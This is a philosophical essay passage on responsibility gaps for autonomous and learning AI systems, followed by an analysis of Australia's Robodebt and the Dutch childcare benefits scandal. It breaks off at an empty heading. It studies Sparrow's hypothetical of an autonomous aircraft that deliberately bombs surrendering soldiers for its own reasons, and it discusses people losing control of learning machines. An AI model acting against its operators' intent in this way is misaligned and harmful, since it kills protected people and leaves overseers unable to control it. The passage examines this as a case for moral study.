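The best-known case is imaginary and comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine had full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences. It also had reasons for the bombing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten other enemy troops, or sought revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. None of these reasons justifies the bombing, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

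Sparrow was writing about machines that might choose their own targets and revise their own beliefs and goals. He did not think the cruise missiles and drones of his day raised a new problem of responsibility. At the time, the US Army planned to have a "robot army" ready by 2012.

Sparrow thinks an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. An army that kills without anyone taking responsibility, he argues, treats its enemies like vermin. The families of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were, and nobody could enforce the laws of war if there were never anyone to prosecute. Sparrow allows for accidents but objects to weapons that by their nature usually leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is also part of what is wrong with landmines.

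The programmers would be at fault for the bombing if they had been negligent, but they need not have been. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

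Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that this comparison may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than ordinary ones, so autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. If the machine really chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does. The more autonomous the machine becomes, the greater the risk of punishing her for a decision she did not control.

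Sparrow thinks the machine itself could be held responsible only if someone could punish it. We could dock its wages, imprison it or destroy it, but he assumes that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way we would take seriously. If we punished the machine and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had gravely wronged it. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person. Its destruction should then trouble us as much as a soldier's death, so sending it into battle would defeat the purpose of building it.

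Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight don't fully control them, but the children don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do. For the foreseeable future, he expects autonomous weapons to be likewise neither fully controlled nor responsible. Deploying them would wrong either the people they kill, if nobody is held responsible for the deaths, or the officer who is punished for them.

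The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Most people would blame a commander who arms a ten-year-old for the civilians the child shoots, and would blame him more because the child cannot take the blame. Sparrow also relies on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for its actions. As he states it, this principle is too strong, because a contract killer acts autonomously and the client is still responsible for the death. Sparrow could fairly answer that the client wanted the death, whereas the officer did not want anyone to bomb prisoners. But then the officer's innocence depends much more on what she intended and could foresee than on how autonomous the machine was.

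### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Before Sparrow, Andreas Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harms for which no one was responsible. Most of his examples were more ordinary than Sparrow's. He was working in a university computing centre when he wrote the paper, and The Irish Times (2023) described him as a programmer turned philosopher.

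Matthias begins with how we normally divide responsibility for machines. Users know what a machine will do from its maker's manual or from common knowledge. If a candle burns a house down during ordinary use, its owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. This division fails when neither the maker nor the user knows what the machine will do. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower learns from the traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift had to try different strategies to learn, and some were bound to be bad. In another example, a robot dog injures a child after learning that galloping saves its battery.

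His argument has six premises, some about control and some about foresight.

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternative actions. (This states both conditions.)
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its makers no longer settle how it behaves. (Control.)
3. Nobody can fully check what such a machine has learned or predict what it will do in a particular situation. (Foresight.)
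4. People often cannot supervise the machine well enough to correct it in time, because it is too fast, has better information, or works where no expert is available. (Control.)
5. The machine is not itself a responsible agent. (Neither. This concerns what sort of thing a machine is.)
6. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs that people can verify are unable to do the same work. (Control, because it removes the alternative of not using them.)

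It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions. Matthias says little to support premise 5, and Sparrow's discussion of punishment is the better source for it.

The argument depends on premise 6. Matthias admits that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. Without that possibility, the manufacturer would have had an obvious alternative and chosen against it.

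Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes his conclusion sound worse than it is. A legislature can make the lift's owner pay for a missed meeting without proof that the owner controlled or foresaw the delay, so the difficult part of the argument concerns blame.

### Accepting a risk nobody can predict

Premise 3 may be true without excusing anyone. Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, imagines equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its user knows that it is dangerous and that she can neither predict nor control it. If she uses it anyway and it hurts someone, she can sensibly be held responsible for the harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whom she will hit either. Responsibility depends on whether she could foresee the kind of harm and how likely it was. Matthias dismisses this sort of knowledge when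 he writes that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people routinely judge risks by such statistics, and we blame them when they ignore the figures.

The best answer is that blame for taking a risk may be too small for the harm. Suppose two officers deploy the same type of aircraft, and both know that it attacked surrendering troops once in 5,000 trials. One aircraft completes its mission without incident and the other kills 40 prisoners. If the second officer is to blame only for taking the risk, she is no more to blame than the first, who knowingly took the same one, yet 40 deaths seem to call for more blame. Nyholm reports a related point by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, that people whose self-driving cars hit someone differ from other users only in their luck. They propose that all users share the cost through a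 tax or compulsory insurance, which would settle the liability but not the blame.

Da Silva holds that a responsibility gap exists whenever the responsibility we can assign under leading theories falls short of what we strongly intuit is due. A gap may therefore remain even when several people are partly to blame.

It is less clear how much we should trust those intuitions. If the officer's risk was reasonable, perhaps because human crews kill prisoners more often than the machine does, the deaths may be a terrible accident for which nobody deserves blame. Many people will resist this because Sparrow stipulates that the machine bombed the soldiers on purpose. Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a gap, which Da Silva quotes, explains their resistance. It requires that a "merely minimal agent", one that can act but cannot be responsible, does something for which no one is responsible, although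 a human who did it would be. The bombing meets these conditions if Sparrow is right about the officer. But a wild bear that kills a hiker would meet them too, and few people think such a death leaves a responsibility gap.

The weapon differs from the bear because people built it and sent it out, and they are responsible for doing so. The case for a mismatch is most convincing when their faults are real but slight and the harm is enormous. This can happen in government, where a small lapse in an office may affect thousands of families.

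### A machine that works for people

Nyholm directs his main reply at premises 2 and 4. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents of a kind, since they pursue goals in response to their surroundings and follow rules. But he argues that they do not act independently, because people set their goals, supervise them, and can stop or update them. He calls this a collaboration in which people are in charge.

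To show how responsibility works in such a partnership, Nyholm describes an adult and a child robbing a bank. The adult, who had the idea and is supervising, is responsible even though the child holds the gun and does most of the work. Nyholm thinks an officer has a similar relationship to a military robot, as do the engineers who adjust it to suit her. Deciding which of these people is most responsible is difficult, and he suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works.

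Nyholm compares two accidents from 2016 to show that responsibility can fall on different parties. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot collided with a truck and its driver died, Tesla insisted that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm thinks Tesla's position makes sense if the driver is an active supervisor, but that the makers are more responsible when they monitor the cars and keep updating them. Tesla also promised to improve its sensors, so a company can evidently deny responsibility for a system while keeping the power to change it.

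In *Instrumental Robots*, Sebastian Köhler (2020) objects that supervising something doesn't make it a collaborator, and that current AI lacks the capacities needed to act together with anyone. He thinks people are responsible for machines in the same way they are responsible for other instruments, including animals they use for some purpose. His objection corrects Nyholm's description without reopening the responsibility gap.

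A defender of the gap can give a better answer by pointing out that the adult wanted the robbery, whereas the officer did not want anyone to kill prisoners. Sharing a goal with a partner makes someone responsible for pursuing it, but less obviously for what the partner does contrary to it. If the child shot a customer, we would still blame the adult, but mainly because he gave a child a gun and anyone could foresee what might happen. The officer's blame would then depend on foresight again, and it might again be too small.

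Nyholm limits his reply to systems that people can stop or update. He accepts that there may be a real responsibility gap if they lose control of an advanced robot altogether. His reply therefore depends on how well people supervise the system. Even if an officer's job is to supervise an aircraft, she is not supervising it while it is out of radio contact for six hours.

### Whether explanations can replace blame

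Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) questions Premise 1's assumption that "responsible" has a single meaning. A case may seem to have a gap only because we are looking for accountability and not for attributability or answerability. In Da Silva's summary, other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps in accountability. After the bombing, for example, the army could explain what the aircraft was for, why the tests did not reveal the problem and what it has changed.

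In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older one about Strawson. Some philosophers, among whom they include Sparrow, think that facts about control, knowledge and other capacities settle who is responsible, and that resentment is at best a guide to those facts. Others follow Strawson in thinking that our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving come first and make people responsible. On that view, a new technology may only require new practices. Oimann and Tollon found no author who took Strawson's side and also believed in the responsibility gap.

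But practices of blame can be mistaken. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them, so those who follow Strawson usually add that blame must also be fitting. This brings back Sparrow's original question of whether it would be fitting to blame the officer. Da Silva also points out that closing a gap in answerability need not close one in accountability, so an army that explains everything perfectly may still have nobody to blame.

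Tigard's reply does help with many everyday cases, in which people mainly want an explanation and an apology. The executive who missed his meeting might be satisfied to learn why the lift did not come, but the families of the 40 prisoners probably would not be satisfied with an explanation.

### Too many people who must answer

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and claims that harms caused by AI leave too many people responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, which he argues requires neither fault nor foresight of the particular outcome, so he rejects premise 1 for this sense of the word. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind.

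He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and say that it had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he had taken care. He owes them a reply, though it may be as short as saying that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control.

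Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. On a foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so is anyone else who contributed and had a duty to guard against crashes, which may include testers, regulators and interface designers. The number of people involved doesn't reduce what each owes to the victims. Nobody is only partly answerable, though one person may have a stronger obligation to reply than another.

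With so many people responsible, it is impractical to make them all answer, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that people in suitable positions could volunteer to answer, which would give others permission to hold them responsible. Ministers sometimes take responsibility in this way without being at fault.

The obvious objection is that there may still be nobody to blame. Kiener responds by asking what purpose blame would serve. A fair system that made people answer for harm would encourage care and show respect for victims, and blame could follow whenever their answers revealed a fault. Those who argue that a responsibility gap remains would have to explain why more is needed.

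The families in Sparrow's example suggest one explanation. They want to know why someone killed men who had surrendered. The officer can say why she sent the aircraft, and an engineer can say why she built it as she did, but neither had any reason to bomb prisoners. The lorry driver's short answer is enough because nobody decided to kill the child. The bombing did involve a decision, or something that looks very like one, but none of the answerable people made it. Kiener shows that the families can get answers, but even many honest answers may not tell them why the prisoners were killed.

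Being responsible is also different from facing consequences. The Irish Times reported Matthias as saying that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". If he is right, part of the problem is that nobody can make powerful people answer for what they do. That is serious, but it is more like the chewing gum than the bombing, because somebody is responsible and is getting away with it.

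### Other gaps, and whether to close them

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that blame, the main subject of the discussion so far, is too narrow a focus, and they distinguish four problems. A culpability gap exists when nobody is a fitting target for blame. A moral accountability gap exists when people who work with a system become less able to understand what they are doing and explain it to one another. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get reasons for what a public body has done. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who design and use a system are not aware enough of their duties to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil them.

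Da Silva thinks that grouping these problems together risks confusion, because they have different causes and solving one may not solve the others. For instance, rules that require explainable AI might give citizens their reasons and still leave nobody to blame. That is a reason to keep the four problems separate, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do, and not to assume that the lack of a culprit is always the worst of them. Someone whose income has stopped may need an explanation more urgently than someone to blame.

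In 2016, John Danaher described another gap, the retribution gap. When a robot kills someone, many people will want to see somebody punished, but the robot is not fit for punishment and perhaps no human deserves it. Nyholm notes that a tax or compulsory insurance is unlikely to satisfy people who want punishment. This gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, so it could exist even where moral responsibility is perfectly clear. It is dangerous mainly because angry people may settle for a scapegoat, such as the most junior person who worked with the system.

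Danaher later made a case for welcoming some gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He argues that many moral choices are tragic, in that every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients will fail someone, and the decision may trouble her for years. People facing such choices sometimes pretend that nothing was lost, sometimes pass the choice to somebody else, and sometimes make it and bear the burden. Passing it to a machine could spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

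This is humane towards doctors, and it is more attractive when both options are about equally bad and people have already agreed on the principles. It is much less attractive in politics. An official who must cut one benefit to protect another also faces a tragic choice, but the people who lose money have a claim to know who made the choice and to vote against that person. They have little reason to welcome a machine that spares the official the discomfort of choosing.

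In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that for the rest we can blame designers, manufacturers or regulators indirectly, for what they did or failed to do earlier. They think the real problem is a control gap. A responsible person recognises reasons and adjusts her conduct to them, and an autonomous machine ought to imitate this well enough to keep its risks morally acceptable. If it doesn't, it has a control gap, even if it hasn't hurt anybody yet. Sparrow's aircraft has one because a white flag does not reliably stop it from attacking.

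Their proposal has the practical advantage that engineers and regulators can look for a control gap before anyone dies. It does not address the complaint that indirect blame may be too small. But if the machine was acceptably safe and everyone was careful, there may be nothing to blame anyone for, and if the machine was not acceptably safe, whoever released it is to blame for more than a slight lapse.

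### From the battlefield to the benefits office

Suppose a ministry lets a learning system set the rules for a housing benefit. The system decides what counts as income and when to suspend a claim, and it revises the rules every month based on past overpayments. It eventually begins suspending the claims of people whose working hours vary from week to week. Some of them cannot pay the rent and lose their homes. Nobody told the system to suspend these claims, but officials chose it and can monitor it or switch it off.

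Premise 1 still holds, at least for blame, because it would be unjust to blame officials for what they could neither have known nor prevented. Premise 5 also holds, unless someone can show that the system is itself a responsible agent. The other four premises are weaker.

Premise 2, that the makers no longer determine how the machine behaves, is true of this system only because officials let it keep learning. Matthias's lift has to adapt continually because traffic in the building changes, but a benefit rule is better if it stays the same for a while, since people need to know it to plan their lives. The ministry could have trained the system, tested its proposed rules on old claims and then frozen them until an official approved a change. The premise was never true of systems that only apply fixed rules, such as HMRC's data match.

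Premise 3, about foresight, holds only briefly. Officials may not have been able to predict that the system would flag people with irregular hours. But they could predict that it would sometimes suspend the wrong people, because every such system does, and they could find out how often by checking a sample. A bombing is over in minutes, whereas a bad benefit rule is applied again every month, and each month brings complaints, appeals and rent arrears. As this evidence builds up, ignorance that was excusable at first may become negligent within months.

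Premise 4, that people cannot supervise the machine in time, mostly fails for the benefit system. Sparrow expected armies to remove human supervisors because battles would become too fast for them and enemies would jam the radio links. The ministry faces no jamming, and a suspension can wait a week for review, though officials may have too many cases to read. Sparrow also described a fighter pilot who makes the final decision but relies on an AI to show her which aircraft are hostile, and he doubted whether she is responsible if it misleads her. An official who monitors the benefit system only through the reports it produces is in much the same position, except that the official has time to ask for the original files and the pilot has only seconds to decide.

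Premise 6 is the weakest. Governments paid housing benefit for decades under rules that people had written and could read, so the ministry can't claim that there was no alternative. It might have that excuse later, if it dismisses the staff who knew the old rules and nobody else can run the payments. Officials would then not dare to switch the system off, because that would stop everyone's rent money. In that case, we should examine the decision to get rid of the alternative.

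So officials who can monitor the system and switch it off have an excuse for the first harms that careful testing could not have revealed, but much less excuse for later ones. Their blame may still be too small for the harm, particularly if each did only a little, and a tenant who has lost her home may reasonably feel that a reprimand for poor monitoring does not match what happened to her. She can also ask why irregular hours should count against anyone. If the official can only say that the system found a pattern, he has explained where the rule came from without justifying it. Unlike the lorry driver, he can still change the rule before it applies again next month.

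## Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal and the officials

The housing ministry is imaginary, but two real governments have acted in similar ways. Australia demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit claimants based on simple arithmetic. The Netherlands drove tens of thousands of families into debt while using a model that learned which claims to treat as suspicious. Public inquiries in both countries have since established in unusual detail what officials knew and when, but no court has convicted any of them.

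### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. It used a fixed rule to compare two sets of figures and involved no machine learning. Claimants told the department what they earned each fortnight, because the law set their benefit fortnight by fortnight. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a longer period, often a whole year. When the figures did not match, the department wrote to the claimant and told her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or agreed that her employer's total was correct, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

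Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. While on benefit she truthfully reports earning nothing. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The system averages this over 26 fortnights and assigns her A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she had no work, so her truthful reports look false. If earning A$1,000 in a fortnight would have reduced her benefit by A$450 (an invented figure), the system calculates an overpayment of A$5,850. The department adds a 10 per cent penalty and demands A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

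The mistake would not have happened if the employer had given the dates of her job, but employers only had to specify the financial year. Averaging is accurate for anyone whose pay is the same all year, but badly wrong for people with irregular work, who are often the ones who need benefits for part of a year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it is particularly unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

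The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explained what changed in an overview included in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Previously, a mismatch only started a review. Staff examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the claimant had to disprove the debt, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

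The system also malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. It sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it counted some wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But the averaging was not a malfunction, because the computer did the division correctly under a rule that officials had chosen.

### The scale of the harm and the compensation

In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release to about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those whose cases the online system had handled. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in 2017 the government took A$11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave, even though she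 had already agreed to a payment plan. Afterwards she could not afford medical care for her sick daughter.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged figures could not prove a debt without further evidence. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the number of people affected at about 450,000.

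Compensation came separately from the refunds, which only returned people's own money. The government first settled a class action for A$112 million, which claimants received in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for a share, so the average share is A$3,800. Some should receive fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

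The claimants' lawyers reopened the first settlement because of what officials had hidden. In a 2021 judgment on the class action, Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that ministers and senior public servants should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they knew the scheme was unlawful. He added that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. Two years later the Royal Commission reported "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis.

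### Two deceptions

Some officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing and authorised the two departments to develop the proposal together. The version that reached a cabinet committee in March said no legislation was necessary, did not mention averaging, and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

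In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mismanaged a conflict of interest. The resulting *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading others, and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. "Corrupt" here refers to performing a public duty dishonestly or breaching public trust, not to taking bribes.

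Withnell was a general manager at Human Services who helped to develop the proposal. On 26 February 2015 Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Withnell's superior, Malisa Golightly, that Social Services' "bottom line" was that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and he rewrote the cabinet document to match. The NACC concluded that he knew this was false. Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual reviews a year but was planning about 867,000 reviews in three years, and it could not achieve the promised savings without automatic averaging.

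There was no evidence that anyone had ordered Withnell to lie. Witnesses described Golightly, who died in 2021, as a bully and said that few subordinates dared to bring her bad news. The NACC thought it most likely that her demands had worn him down. It was not satisfied that he also meant to deceive the cabinet. By then he may have accepted an argument from two colleagues who had worked on the design. Staff had long used averaging as a last resort when a thorough search turned up nothing better, and the colleagues saw no difference in principle between that and averaging the income of everyone who failed to answer a letter. The two officials Withnell had misled came to accept this argument, and by the time the cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March, they knew that it did use averaging.

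Wilson seems to have believed Withnell's assurance for longer than her own staff did. By 2017 she knew it was false, and she misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments and was examining Robodebt. The Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The NACC found that Wilson intentionally left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, the department sent it with an explanation that she knew to be misleading. The department said that Human Services had adjusted its use of averaging in 2015, that Social Services had therefore dropped its demand for legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

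In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and officials cited his report against critics from then on. The deception could have failed, because he had the 2014 advice by then, and the Royal Commission thought the explanation that came with it made no sense. But he decided not to question in his report whether the law allowed averaging.

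### Why nobody was charged

The NACC would have considered it appropriate to refer both officials to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. It can compel witnesses to answer questions even when the answers incriminate them, but, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains, prosecutors cannot use those answers against the witness. The best evidence against Withnell and Wilson included their own admissions to the NACC. Without those admissions, the NACC thought a jury could reasonably doubt what Withnell had intended and whether Wilson had removed the advice.

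This bargain is defensible, since without it the public might never have learned what happened. But it means that the interviews that established who was at fault could not be used to convict them.

### Where the two commissions disagree

The Royal Commission had made findings against all six people. It found, for example, that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had told the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers not to deliver a critical report, although her department later paid for it. The NACC heard more evidence and decided it was more likely that Golightly had stopped the report without Campbell's involvement.

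The Royal Commission and the NACC disagree most sharply over Morrison. The Royal Commission reasoned that he had read in February that the scheme needed legislation, then in March took the cabinet a proposal saying it did not. In the Commission's view, he should have asked why, and because he didn't, he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". The NACC accepted his evidence that he had seen no relevant inconsistency. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in that budget. The heads of both departments had vouched for it, and the committee worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. Even if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. The NACC also found that averaging as a last resort was a long-standing practice, which lends some support to testimony by Morrison that the Royal Commission had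 called untrue.

In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) expressed sympathy for those affected and blamed the failures of his time as minister on officials who had not given ministers accurate advice.

The NACC and the Royal Commission differ on some facts, but they also asked different questions. The NACC asked whether Morrison had breached a personal duty of honesty or good faith. The Royal Commission also asked whether he had done what his office required, which even an honest minister can fail to do. The NACC's answer is persuasive on the narrower question, because nobody produced evidence that he knew. It is less persuasive on the wider one, because although a heavy workload explains why ministers did not read the proposals closely, they had some power over how the cabinet worked. The NACC agreed with many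 of the Royal Commission's criticisms and stressed that serious maladministration is often not corruption.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australian law protected claimants, and officials got round it. In the Netherlands the law itself did much of the damage.

The Dutch state covers much of the cost of childcare for working parents through a benefit, which the tax administration pays in advance and settles later. For years the administration treated entitlement as all or nothing. Suppose a parent received €9,000 towards care costing €10,000 but could prove she had paid only €900 of her €1,000 share. The administration would demand back the whole €9,000, while a proportionate rule would have cost her only a small part of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this practice until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed proportionate repayment.

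The administration used machine learning at an earlier stage, to choose whom to check. From 2013 a self-learning risk model scored applications by how closely they resembled past claims with errors, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewing officials were not told why a file had scored high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The discrimination may also have reinforced itself, since a model that learns from the results of checks will find more errors among the people whom staff check most.

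Officials often found suspects without the model, and a high score did not oblige them to ruin a family. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action and the administration set up a fraud team. In its best-known case, the team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the administration stopped the benefits of roughly 300 families who used the agency, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments, so some had to find tens of thousands of euros at once.

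The Dutch government first estimated that the scandal had harmed about 26,000 parents. Nearly 70,000 eventually asked it to recognise them as victims, and it has accepted roughly 40,000. Many had lost their savings or their homes. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,600 children from affected families in care, though its figures do not show how often the debts were the reason.

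As in Australia, officials received awkward legal advice. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the administration, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In 2024 Palmen became the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage.

A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. The report criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself, and found that the administration had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

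A week earlier the Public Prosecution Service had decided not to open a criminal investigation. The finance ministry had reported its own tax administration for possible discrimination and extortion by officials. The prosecutors refused mainly because the administration is part of the state, which Dutch law makes immune from prosecution for its governing tasks. They also saw too little reason to suspect individual officials of a crime.

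A second, fuller parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers and officials under oath in 2023. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and Law", 2024), concluded that the legislature, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that it could happen again.

### The problem of many hands

When so many people contribute, each person's share of the blame can seem too small to matter. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and rejected two simple solutions. One is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything, which in Australia would mean blaming a minister for a lie told two levels below him. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, which would treat the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice no differently from the official who kept it from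 the Ombudsman.

Thompson preferred to assess each person's responsibility separately. In his view, an official is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped cause it and she was neither excusably ignorant nor compelled. She is still responsible even if others contributed or somebody else would have done the same in her place.

These questions have fairly clear answers in the case of Robodebt. The colleagues who thought averaging needed no legislation were sincere, but their ignorance was careless. The NACC found that their branch knew very little social security law and had not properly involved the department's lawyers. Withnell was under pressure from a frightening superior, which reduces his blame but does not remove it, because he was not compelled. The officials he misled have a good excuse for believing him on 27 February, but a much weaker one for accepting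 averaging a few weeks later.

The Dutch case is harder, because many of the people involved were applying the law as the highest court understood it. A junior official who demanded the full €9,000 in 2015 could say that judges had approved such demands. The judges could say that they were following parliament, and members of parliament could say that they had never intended this result. Each excuse is partly true, but none applies to the decisions to treat every client of a suspected agency as a suspect and to use nationality as a sign of risk.

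Thompson returned to the problem in 2014 and argued that inquiries should also look for the people who could have changed how the organisation worked, and that governments should give someone that task in advance. HMRC's benefit exercise, which had no single official in charge, illustrates his concern. The NACC suggested that an independent lawyer should certify such proposals before the cabinet sees them, which would similarly make one identifiable person answer for the legal question.

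### What ministers owe

The convention of ministerial responsibility is parliamentary government's older answer to the problem of many hands. As the NACC explains it, at least one elected official must answer to parliament for every government decision, whether or not that person is at fault. Morrison could therefore be responsible to the cabinet for his department's failings without being to blame for them.

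The convention requires ministers to answer to parliament whether or not they are to blame. Monash Lens argues that Australian ministers can now escape by saying that they were not advised. If that were enough, the convention would be useless in the cases it exists for, since ministers rarely know the details that turn out to matter. A minister who was not advised must still explain to parliament why the department failed to advise him and what he did to encourage officials to bring him bad news.

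Kiener goes further than this convention in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), suggesting that people could volunteer to answer for a harm even if nobody was answerable to begin with. He compares this to consent. Just as a patient can make an operation permissible by agreeing to it, someone who has incurred no responsibility for a harm could make herself answerable for it, even after it has happened. He rejects a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for what their autonomous weapons do. Kiener seems right to stop at answerability, because a promise can create a duty to answer for a harm but cannot make an innocent person guilty.

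Palmen is close to the person he has in mind. She had warned against the wrong done to the parents, and by accepting the post she took on a duty to answer to them for it. Such people are useful when those who did the damage have died, retired or forgotten. But only her superiors knew why they had ignored her memo, so she could not tell the parents.

Volunteering to take responsibility can also protect the guilty. Thompson warned that a leader's claim to take full responsibility may become a ritual that ends the inquiry and does him little harm. It is safer if the volunteer promises both to speak for the people involved and to find out what each of them did.

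### Whether resignation answers the injured

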